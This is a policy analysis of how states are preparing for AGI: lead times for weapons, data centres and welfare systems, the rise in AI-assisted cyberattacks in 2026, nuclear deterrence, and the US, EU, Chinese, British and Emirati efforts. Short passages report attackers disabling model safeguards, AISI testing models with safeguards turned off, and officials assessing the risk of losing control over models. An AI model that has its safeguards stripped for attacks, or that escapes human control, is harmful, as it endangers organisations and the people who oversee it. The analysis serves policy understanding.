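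Creating artificial programmers at the "touch of a button" also requires hardware. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI. If each artificial programmer needed five chips, a million programmers would use roughly the whole stock. A state with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many programmers, even with an identical copy of the model.

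### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

A much weaker version of Mitre's scenario has already begun. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that companies normally use to test their own security. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that such tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

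None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Attackers were taking only minutes to find forgotten keys and unprotected connections that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Their tools were noisy and so easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that later ones might be harder to detect.

Defenders were using AI too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, credits AI with helping to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Major suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. When Horne spoke in early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three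 weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. If it did begin then, governments may need a couple of months to notice such a change, even though their allies had warned in June that it was only months away.

So far this is evidence of cheaper attacks, not of a wonder weapon. But the NCSC's reassurance covers only the attacks it had seen, and on 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from much stronger models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls, and AISI had not planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best result from any model was a completed attack on a small, weakly defended network.

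AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models for attacks. An attacker with an equally capable open model could also disable any safeguards it had. In its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC wrote that progress at the frontier "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Good practice may therefore keep out nearly all of today's attackers but be inadequate once models like these are widely available.

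### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that even a few months might be enough. He thought billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a two-year lead would be worth at least 20 years at the old pace. He compared this to the Gulf War, when an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died.

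Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the newly designed weapons in enormous numbers. He thinks the leading country could even eliminate a rival's nuclear forces by tracking its submarines and mobile launchers with better sensors, sabotaging its weapons with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks that having them is crucial. Until they were invented, an attacker generally had to defeat a country's armed forces before it could devastate the population. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear arsenal makes it very hard to invade. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which states bid by accepting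 a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win a nuclear crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon's definition of AGI includes superintelligence, so he is answering Aschenbrenner's actual claim.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. The attacker would have to destroy every target, just as the defenders of a computer system have to fix every flaw. With a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To reduce the risk that any survive to 1 percent, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each.

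The attacker also has to know that the figure is 99.99 percent and not 99. Operators of an air traffic system can learn from many thousands of flights, but nobody can rehearse a full nuclear strike on a real enemy. AGI could run better simulations, but they would depend on guesses about how thousands of machines and people would behave on the day, and the attacker could only find out whether those guesses were correct by attacking.

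The target can use decoys to make the problem harder still. If it hides 100 real launchers among 900 decoys, the attacker must hit 1,000 objects or identify the real ones almost without error. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues in his book on AI and nuclear war that no computer could reliably combine all the sensor data needed to tell them apart. The target can also spread its weapons out. The United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, out of reach of enemy ships.

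A state can protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattacks by isolating them from outside networks, which is known as air-gapping. Some messages still have to go by radio, but the state can encrypt them and add random codes from printed tables. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

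Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to build. The other side could build missiles that change course at random, or smuggle small bombs into the defender's cities in advance. Drug smugglers get past border guards every day, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

Some of these precautions are frightening. For example, a missile that needs no contact after launch is safe from hacking, but nobody can call it back. Fearon accepts that states might run serious risks to restore deterrence, but he doesn't think AGI would let one state conquer another that had taken these precautions.

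Fearon's argument is much less reassuring for states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally willing to take risks for them. He points out that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. But he doesn't rule out a temporary advantage for a state that could disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own.

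### What would have to be true for Fearon to be wrong

Fearon assumes that states will respond to new threats in time. He would be wrong if one state learned to find or disable nuclear forces faster than its rival could change them. Pruet and colleagues give the example of AI making research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

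This has some technical basis. Superconductors can detect the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull with exceptional sensitivity, but current ones need extreme cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. AI has shown some promise in the search for materials that work at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026. An attacker would also need to disable every land-based launcher at the same time.

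An attacker would find it easier to combine a very good first strike with very good missile defences than to make either nearly perfect. If a strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 enemy weapons, one survives on average. If missile defences then have a 99 percent chance of stopping each survivor, the chance that none gets through is about 99 percent. However, the attacker couldn't fully test either system, and missile defences wouldn't stop bombs that the enemy had already smuggled into the attacker's country.

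The calculation also treats the weapons as independent of one another. If all 100 shared a component or command link, one hidden flaw in it could disable them all. Fearon's case therefore depends on states isolating their systems and using different kinds of weapons. He concedes that none of this would help if AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders or officers, though he considers that fanciful.

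Finally, a leader would have to trust the plan enough to risk losing several cities. A reckless leader might attack without good odds, and two governments might each fear that the other was about to strike. An attack in either case would kill people, but it would not show that AGI had made a first strike reliable.

On balance, Fearon has the better argument for the first few years after AGI, because the leading state in Aschenbrenner's scenario would still have to build its new weapons while its rivals built decoys. Fearon's argument is weaker over ten or twenty years if AI does speed up military science, because replacing a submarine fleet takes that long.

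### Growth, taxes, jobs and foreign suppliers

Faster growth would give a state more to spend on research, weapons and influence abroad. How much more depends on which growth forecast is right. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected growth of 3.5 percent a year with very capable AI. After 20 years at that rate, an economy would be 21 percent larger than one that started at the same size and grew at 2.5 percent.

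Pruet and colleagues cite an Epoch AI model that predicts a much larger effect. In that model, if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the biggest so far, world productivity doubles in three years, growing about 26 percent a year. If two countries started with equal economies and one grew at that rate while the other grew at 2.5 percent, the first economy would be 2.8 times as large as the second after five years. The richer country still couldn't invade a nuclear-armed rival, if Fearon is right, but it could outspend that rival in almost every other area.

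Governments wouldn't automatically collect much more revenue if AI raised output. Many of them tax wages more heavily than profits, and AI may move income from wages to profits. Suppose a country produces €100 billion a year, of which €60 billion goes to wages taxed at 30 percent and €40 billion to profits taxed at 15 percent. The government collects €24 billion. If AI raises output to €130 billion but wages fall to €40 billion and profits rise to €90 billion, revenue rises only to €25.5 billion. If €30 billion of those profits goes untaxed to a foreign AI company, revenue falls to €21 billion, which is less than the government collected before output grew.

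Unemployment would make this worse, because the state would collect less tax and have more people to support. The economists expected even very capable AI to shrink the labour force only over decades, which would give governments time to change their taxes. If the same fall happened within three years, they might not have enough time. A government dealing with mass layoffs would also have less money and attention for defence.

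A state that depended on a foreign AI supplier could lose tax revenue, and if its hospitals, banks and armed forces relied on the supplier's models, the supplier or its government could also raise the price or threaten to cut off access. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output a country could sustain with its own computing power, and how quickly it could redirect that power in an emergency. The second measure matters because a country may have plenty of chips that belong to private companies and are already in use for other work.

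Other states would depend most on the United States and China if the most useful AI required enormous computing power, because then perhaps only those two could build it. If it required little, more states could build their own, but so could small groups that wanted weapons.

AI might also make states less dependent on imported materials. Researchers are using it to look for substitutes for rare earth elements. An earlier invention, the Haber-Bosch process, allowed Germany to make explosives with less imported saltpetre. Pruet and colleagues warn that such independence can weaken alliances, because countries that no longer need each other's materials have one less reason to cooperate.

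### Inventing AI or spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he argues that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across their whole economies, and not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. This takes schools and training institutions that teach large numbers of people to use the technology, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

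Suppose country A has the best AI, which makes the firms that use it 50 percent more productive, but only 10 percent of its economy uses it. Country B has an older model that makes firms 30 percent more productive, and 60 percent of its economy uses it. A's productivity rises by 5 percent and B's by 18 percent. A would need to more than triple the share of its economy that uses AI to match B.

The cyberattacks of 2026 fit this pattern. If ordinary good practice can stop nearly all of them, a country whose hospitals and town councils follow it is safer than one with better AI laboratories but careless administrators. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point about armed forces to Pruet and colleagues, comparing a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

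Ding (2023) limited this claim himself, telling the Senate Intelligence Committee that his evidence concerned long-term economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security. A state could be slow to spread AI through its economy and still build a dangerous cyberweapon with a few hundred people. The history he studied may also be a poor guide to AGI, which might help with its own adoption in ways no earlier technology could. A country can adopt only what it can buy, copy or build, so being good at adoption won't help rivals much if the inventor keeps its best systems to itself.

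China seems to be focusing on adoption. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) says that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. Ding doubts that they are well placed to do this. He told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that China was worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them. In *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the *South China Morning Post*, he described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" that would take decades. If he is right, a country that gets AGI a year after its rival loses little, but if Aschenbrenner is right, that year could decide the contest before most firms have begun to adopt the technology.

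## How long states take to prepare and how far they have got

The claim that preparation takes years is easier to check than most claims about AGI, because governments have done similar work before. That work has taken from a month to more than fifteen years. A state with only five years left could still finish a good deal of it, but little military hardware.

### Lead times

New weapons are among the slowest things a state can buy. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, examined 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes and found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to over 12 years. At that pace, a programme started now would deliver in 2039. GAO expects the average to rise further, because several programmes have postponed important steps without changing their delivery dates.

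The Pentagon's faster acquisition route is meant to take five years. But between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that used it began with technology that wasn't ready, and some ended without producing anything the armed forces could use. Electronics, like ships, can take years to deliver. According to a GAO study of waste, the Army has tried three times in eight years to get augmented-reality headgear and still has none that works in the field.

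Changing an existing weapon can take nearly as long as building a new one. Even modest modifications to a warhead typically take a decade, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Shipbuilders formally began the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031.

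Officials also have to ask for money early. The Pentagon starts preparing a budget about two years before it can spend the money. The European Commission proposed the EU's 2028–2034 budget in July 2025, two and a half years before it takes effect. If that budget turns out as rigid as the current one, a programme left out of it will have to compete for money from a very small flexible reserve.

Approval for a new data centre in Europe takes about 48 months on average, according to Negele and colleagues. Construction might add a year or two, for a total of five or six years. Getting a power supply can take as long. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in *Queued Up* (2024) that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from its request to join the grid. Since most of the European delay is paperwork, faster approvals could save more time than faster construction.

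The time needed to stop another state from stealing an AI model is harder to estimate. A thief needs to copy only the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of protection, the highest of which should stop most attacks by the most capable states. They thought companies would need years of work and help from government security agencies to reach it. Congress has since told the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by other states, according to Lawfare. Companies would still have to rebuild their networks to follow the guidance, and they might never notice a successful theft.

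How long a government takes to hire experts depends mostly on its hiring rules. Britain's AISI assembled a team of leading researchers within three months of its creation in 2023, because the government had exempted it from many civil-service rules on hiring and pay. In 2022, the Pentagon gave an office the job of overseeing its responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

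The time laws take also varies. The American law in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) orders the Pentagon to plan for AGI. The proposal dates from March 2025 and became law nine months later, but the committee it creates doesn't have to report until the end of January 2027. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's first rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, more than four years later. Lawmakers had to write many of those rules after ChatGPT came out.

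Welfare systems can take as long to introduce as submarines take to build. The British government set out its plans for Universal Credit, which combines several benefits into one payment, in November 2010. It took the first claims in April 2013 and planned to finish by 2017, but it was still moving people off the old benefits in 2025. The pandemic furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of staff who couldn't work, was much faster. The government announced it on 20 March 2020 and opened it for claims a month later. It could do this because employers had been sending payroll data to the tax authority every payday since 2013.

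Countries have to agree on an international tax as well as administer it. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax for large multinationals in October 2021, and the first of them began applying it around the start of 2024. A similar tax on AI profits might take as long to introduce, even after countries agreed on it. Within the EU, every member state must consent to measures that harmonise indirect taxes or social security.

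Suppose a state starts each measure at the end of 2026 and needs it by the time AGI first exists. The typical lead times then give these results:

| Measure | Lead time | AGI at end of 2028 | AGI at end of 2031 | AGI at end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major new weapon | Over 12 years | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Modified warhead | About 10 years | Too late | Too late | On time only if nothing slips |
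| Weapon bought by the fast route | 5 years if the technology is ready | Too late | On time only if nothing slips | On time |
| New defence budget | About 2 years | On time only if nothing slips | On time | On time |
| Large European data centre | 5–6 years | Too late | Probably too late | On time |
| American power project | About 5 years | Too late | On time only if nothing slips | On time |
| Model weights secured against leading states | Several years, very uncertain | Partly done | Possible | Probably on time |
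| Team of AI experts | 3 months to over 4 years | On time with special hiring rules | On time | On time |
| Legislation | 9 months to over 4 years | Simple laws only | On time | On time |
| Emergency pay through an existing payroll system | 1 month | On time | On time | On time |
| New welfare system | About 15 years | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| International tax | Over 2 years after agreement | Too late | On time if states agree soon | On time |

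The deadline would be later for welfare if employers adopt AGI slowly, and earlier for security if AI becomes dangerous before it is general. Most of the lead times come from America and Europe, and some come from a single case. A state that builds data centres faster than Europe, or buys weapons faster than the Pentagon, could finish more before the deadline.

### Defence plans from before capable AI

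Generous and colleagues make the more basic criticism that the United States developed its current weapons programmes and strategy over decades when almost nobody expected capable AI. A planner who orders a submarine has to guess what science will let an enemy do during the submarine's service life. They describe planning as having relied on two clocks, one for defence projects and one for science, and say AI will put them out of step.

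They offer three cases in which AI has already beaten the old pace:

- In a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the hardest ones rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have had to wait until the 2070s for the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has already reached.
- An AI weather model runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations. Faster computers alone would not have given that speed-up until 2045.
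- AI predicted nearly 400,000 new stable materials. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, so the old methods would have taken 160 years.

These are some of AI's most famous successes, and fields picked at random would show less dramatic results. Predicting a material is also only an early step towards a stealthier aircraft, since somebody still has to make the material, test it and find a way to produce it cheaply. Still, the cases show that extrapolating from past progress can be wrong by decades, which is enough for the argument about planning.

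OpenAI's submarine example, in which AI speeds up detection research tenfold from 2030, applies the same reasoning to a particular weapon. By 2040, Pruet and colleagues calculate, the science would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected when the last Columbia submarine retires. Their figures imply a retirement date of about 2080. The tenfold rate would deliver the science planners expected in 2080 by 2035, only four years after the first submarine is due to be finished:

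2030 + (2080 − 2030) / 10 = 2035.

The tenfold figure is an assumption, and experiments at sea may speed up far less than calculations. If research only doubled in speed, science would reach the 2080 level in 2055, when the submarines would be halfway through their service lives.

A rival with the scientific knowledge to detect submarines would still have to build a network of sensors and put it in the water. If that took 12 years, the rival would have a working network in 2047 in the tenfold case and 2067 in the twofold case. The United States would have some of that time to develop countermeasures if it noticed what its rival was doing. The example is therefore a good reason not to depend on one kind of weapon for fifty years, but it is weak evidence that submarines will become useless as soon as AGI arrives.

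Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent warnings. OpenAI also sells AI to governments. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little to measure AI's effect on science and have no sound way to project it.

### What an emergency can speed up

The best argument for worrying less about lead times is that governments skip their usual procedures when they are frightened enough. COVID vaccines are a good test of this because the dates are clear. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The American company Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its experimental vaccine on 16 March, and the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop and produce vaccines on 15 May. Large trials of the first two American-backed vaccines began on 27 July. Pfizer and BioNTech reported success on 9 November, and the American regulator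 authorised their vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after the sequence was published. The fastest vaccine before that, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

Governments saved a lot of time by ordering doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, which let companies build up production during the trials. But nobody could speed up the last stage of the trials, because researchers had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease.

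The eleven months also leave out most of the work. Scientists had been studying vaccines based on messenger RNA for about thirty years, and research on SARS and MERS had already shown them which part of a coronavirus to target. The furlough scheme similarly depended on a seven-year-old payroll system. GAO likewise found that the Pentagon's fast route for weapons works badly when the technology isn't ready at the start.

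An emergency could therefore greatly shorten some of the lead times in the table. European governments could approve a data centre in months if they wanted to, and ministries could suspend their hiring rules immediately. A crisis would save much less time on a new submarine or a welfare system that has no suitable database.

Nearly 300,000 Americans had died of COVID by the time the regulator authorised the vaccine, even though governments could see the emergency. The arrival of AGI might be less obvious, particularly if a company first built it for internal use. If AI then went from automating coding to outperforming human researchers within a year, as the AI Futures Project thinks possible, an eleven-month emergency programme might finish only after the most dangerous changes had happened.

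### The United States

In the May 2025 talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), Mark Beall, who used to work at the Pentagon, said the United States had perhaps 1,000 days to prepare for AGI. He thought many people in Washington either hadn't heard that AGI could be near or discounted the idea. He offered no calculation for the 1,000 days. More than half of them have now passed, and Washington is no longer ignoring the subject.

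The most explicit preparation is the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. Congress ordered the Pentagon to create it by 1 April 2026, with the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as its leaders. Its job is to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess rivals' efforts to build it, and write a strategy for using and overseeing advanced AI, including ways for people to override it. The law doesn't define AGI, so the committee will have to choose its own definition.

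The law assigns a great deal of work to a committee of thirteen senior officials that has to meet only once every three months. At that rate, it could meet three times between the April deadline and the report due on 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders will be able to see whether the committee has produced a plan or only described the problem. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027, almost three years before the Metaculus median forecast for AGI. In June 2026 an amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed adding an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the duties of the Pentagon's chief AI office.

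The Pentagon has moved faster on the AI that already exists. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (January 2026) aims to put the newest models into use within 30 days of their public release. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues had complained that the United States could make little use of the most powerful models for many important defence needs, because it lacked suitable computers and its purchasing was too slow. Six months later the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August to a Pentagon portal that already offered Gemini.

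Staff can log in to the portal and use it, so in that sense it is working capacity. But that doesn't show that commanders have changed how they plan or fight, which was the subject of Danzig's warning about a military with its jaw wired shut.

In June 2026 President Trump also signed a memo telling national security agencies to use AI faster and to protect leading models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a separate voluntary scheme under which the NSA would use a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models. The administration had announced a "Tech Force" in December 2025 to bring in more engineers, according to Johnivan's *Trump’s New Tech Force to Consist of ‘Elite Corps of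 Engineers’* (2025).

The most prominent recent step is the "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump has been trying to rebrand all AI as "super intelligence", so the name is weak evidence of what the government expects. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but kept its mission the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

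The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess three kinds of risk: threats to computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use dangers, and loss of control over models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other incidents.

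That reporting system could be the task force's most useful product, since the government can't respond to an emergency inside a company without knowing about it. The system is still only planned, and the accord that the companies signed with the White House in September is voluntary. As of December 2026, the task force has a charter and a deadline but has not shown that it can detect or stop anything.

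### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A state may also lose access to a leading model after learning to use it. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of military systems and contracts.

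Courts have disagreed about whether the government may designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

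The government reasonably worries that a company able to change its model, or refuse a particular use of it, could deprive the armed forces of a tool in the middle of a war. The Pentagon would not buy a missile that its manufacturer could disable. But Anthropic is the company where METR found the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. If one company reached AGI well before the others, a government that had excluded it would have to reverse its decision in a hurry, take control of the company or do without its AGI.

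The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that having the best AI companies in its own country doesn't guarantee a government access to their models. Other leading companies have agreed to supply the Pentagon, so the dispute doesn't mean it lacks good AI. A government can prepare for such disputes by settling the terms of use before it depends on a model, and by testing whether it can switch suppliers. Neither step needs a twelve-year programme, but the dispute has already lasted longer than the 30 days in which the Pentagon hopes to adopt a new model.

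### Europe

Negele and colleagues looked at how well European governments understand AI, what resources they control and whether their policies fit together. They concluded in late 2025 that Europe wasn't adequately prepared for AGI on any of these counts.

The EU's AI Office has unusual legal powers to demand information from AI companies, but its starting budget of €46 million was less than half of what Britain first gave AISI. It also has trouble hiring and can't work on defence or national security, which belong to the member states. France has combined several existing bodies into a national AI security institute. Germany has small groups of experts in many ministries but no equivalent institute. Negele and colleagues think this weakness is one of the easier ones to fix, because Europe has the experts and mainly needs to hire them.

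Computing power is a bigger problem. The EU has an estimated 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China. These figures are rough because they come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputers. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which means growing by 17 to 25 percent a year. American capacity may triple between 2023 and 2027, which would mean growing by about 32 percent a year, so the EU could meet its target and still fall further behind.

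European policy is also spread across many programmes. The InvestAI initiative aims to raise €200 billion, of which only about €7 billion is new public money. A single member state can block some decisions about budgets and taxes, as Hungary did when it delayed an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine. Negele and colleagues recommend that the Commission's president order an AGI preparedness report, to be finished within six months. They model it on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, but a year after that report was delivered, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations. If work on an AGI report began in January 2027 and the EU implemented it at the same rate, about one in nine of its recommendations would be fully in place by the summer of 2028.

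EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), von der Leyen said Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. A year earlier the plan had been for three to five. She also said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

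At the end of November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030, according to EUbusiness (*Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*, 2026). If the share is now 5 percent and the world's capacity triples by then, Europe would need nine times its present capacity in four years. At the average pace of approval, a site that applied today would not have permission to build until the end of 2030. The target is therefore unrealistic unless governments approve sites much faster or most of the capacity goes into sites that already have permission.

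### China

China's published plans are mainly about spreading AI through the economy. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "AI+" Initiative* in August 2025. The document sets targets of more than 70 percent uptake of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The goal for 2035 is an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation, and it sets no date for AGI.

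In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making group, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The city of Beijing published measures to support it the following month. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. Neither meaning implies a national plan with a deadline.

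The public documents therefore support the view that China is planning more for wide adoption than for AGI. They can't rule out a secret programme, and a Chinese company could build AGI without an official target. It is also hard to tell how much the adoption targets will achieve. People who buy new phones with an AI assistant might count towards the 70 percent even if they never use the assistant for work.

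China's working capacity is easier to see in its infrastructure. According to Negele and colleagues, China plans energy centrally, has invested heavily in sources from renewables to nuclear power, and places new data centres near large power supplies. Generous and colleagues believe that Chinese AI companies already work closely with the armed forces, which could spare China some of the delay the Pentagon has had in getting access to models. They make this point to contrast China with the United States and don't examine how well the arrangement works.

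### Britain and the United Arab Emirates

Britain has put more effort into understanding advanced AI than any other European country. In 2025, its government added £240 million to AISI's initial £100 million. AISI has a team that tracks warning signs and briefs senior officials. Negele and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 300 people at AISI and its parent ministry work on AI policy and on understanding how AI is likely to develop.

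AISI already tests leading models and publishes the results. Its December 2026 tests of OpenAI's models gave the NCSC a reason to warn organisations before equally capable models became widely available. But organisations such as hospitals still have to repair their computers after a warning. AISI also depends on American companies for access to their models, and the American government could stop them from sharing if it came to see the models as military secrets.

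The United Arab Emirates has prepared in almost the opposite way, using its money and cheap energy to attract computing power. It plans an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that its backers describe as the largest outside the United States. Negele and colleagues report that Washington could let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. That is as many as the EU's five gigafactories would have held in total under the 2025 plan.

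In return, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres on a similar scale and to align its security standards with American ones. A campus can run useful AI for hospitals and ministries whether or not AGI arrives, so the investment doesn't depend entirely on short timelines. However, the plan needs American export permission, and Washington has changed its rules before. The Biden administration drew up limits on chip exports that covered 18 EU countries, many of them NATO allies, and its successor revoked them. The UAE can build power stations and data halls faster than Europe, but it can't control how quickly the United States approves the chips.

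## Planning when the arrival date is uncertain

Credible forecasts of AGI run from 2027 to after 2050. A government that waits to see which forecast is right will find out too late to finish the preparations that take longest. So it has to decide now which preparations to start, and what evidence would lead it to start the others.

### Why being late may cost more than being early

The usual argument for starting now is that preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early. A state that prepares for AGI in 2030 and gets it in 2050 has spent some money too early, and can correct this by spending less the following year. If it plans for 2050 and AGI arrives in 2030, it may face dangerous systems without safeguards and rivals with better plans, and it may never be able to correct the mistake.

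In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a workshop for Canadian officials, Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that it would be "irresponsible" for governments to have no plans for AGI or superintelligence, even if there were only a five percent chance of it arriving within five years.

However, early action can divert money from present problems and favour large companies over start-ups. Sarma and colleagues add that strict rules on open models could concentrate power in a few laboratories, and that badly designed limits could deprive defenders of useful AI tools.

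Very broad restrictions would be expensive. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025) compares a future in which AI only assists people with one in which it works autonomously. Giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would be worthwhile only if the other benefits, such as safety or stability, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP.

Early measures may also fit the wrong technology. The EU had this problem with its AI Act, which it proposed before ChatGPT came out. If a state designs its safeguards around language models and AGI turns out to be something else, the state may have to pay for safeguards again.

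The most serious objection is still that a large enough estimate of the loss can justify any spending. If somebody puts the loss at 50 million times the cost of acting, a 1 in 50 million chance of it is enough to justify acting, and nobody can tell such a chance from zero. The same reasoning supports opposite policies. Fear that a rival will get AGI first could justify a crash programme to build it, while fear of losing control of AGI could justify a ban.

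Sarma and colleagues think officials may pay too little attention to the downsides of acting early, because those downsides are spread out and slow to appear, while a disaster is vivid and easy to blame on someone. But governments also neglect disasters they have foreseen. Participants in the Canadian workshop cited COVID-19, for which governments were unprepared despite years of warnings about pandemics.

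### What a three-year delay costs

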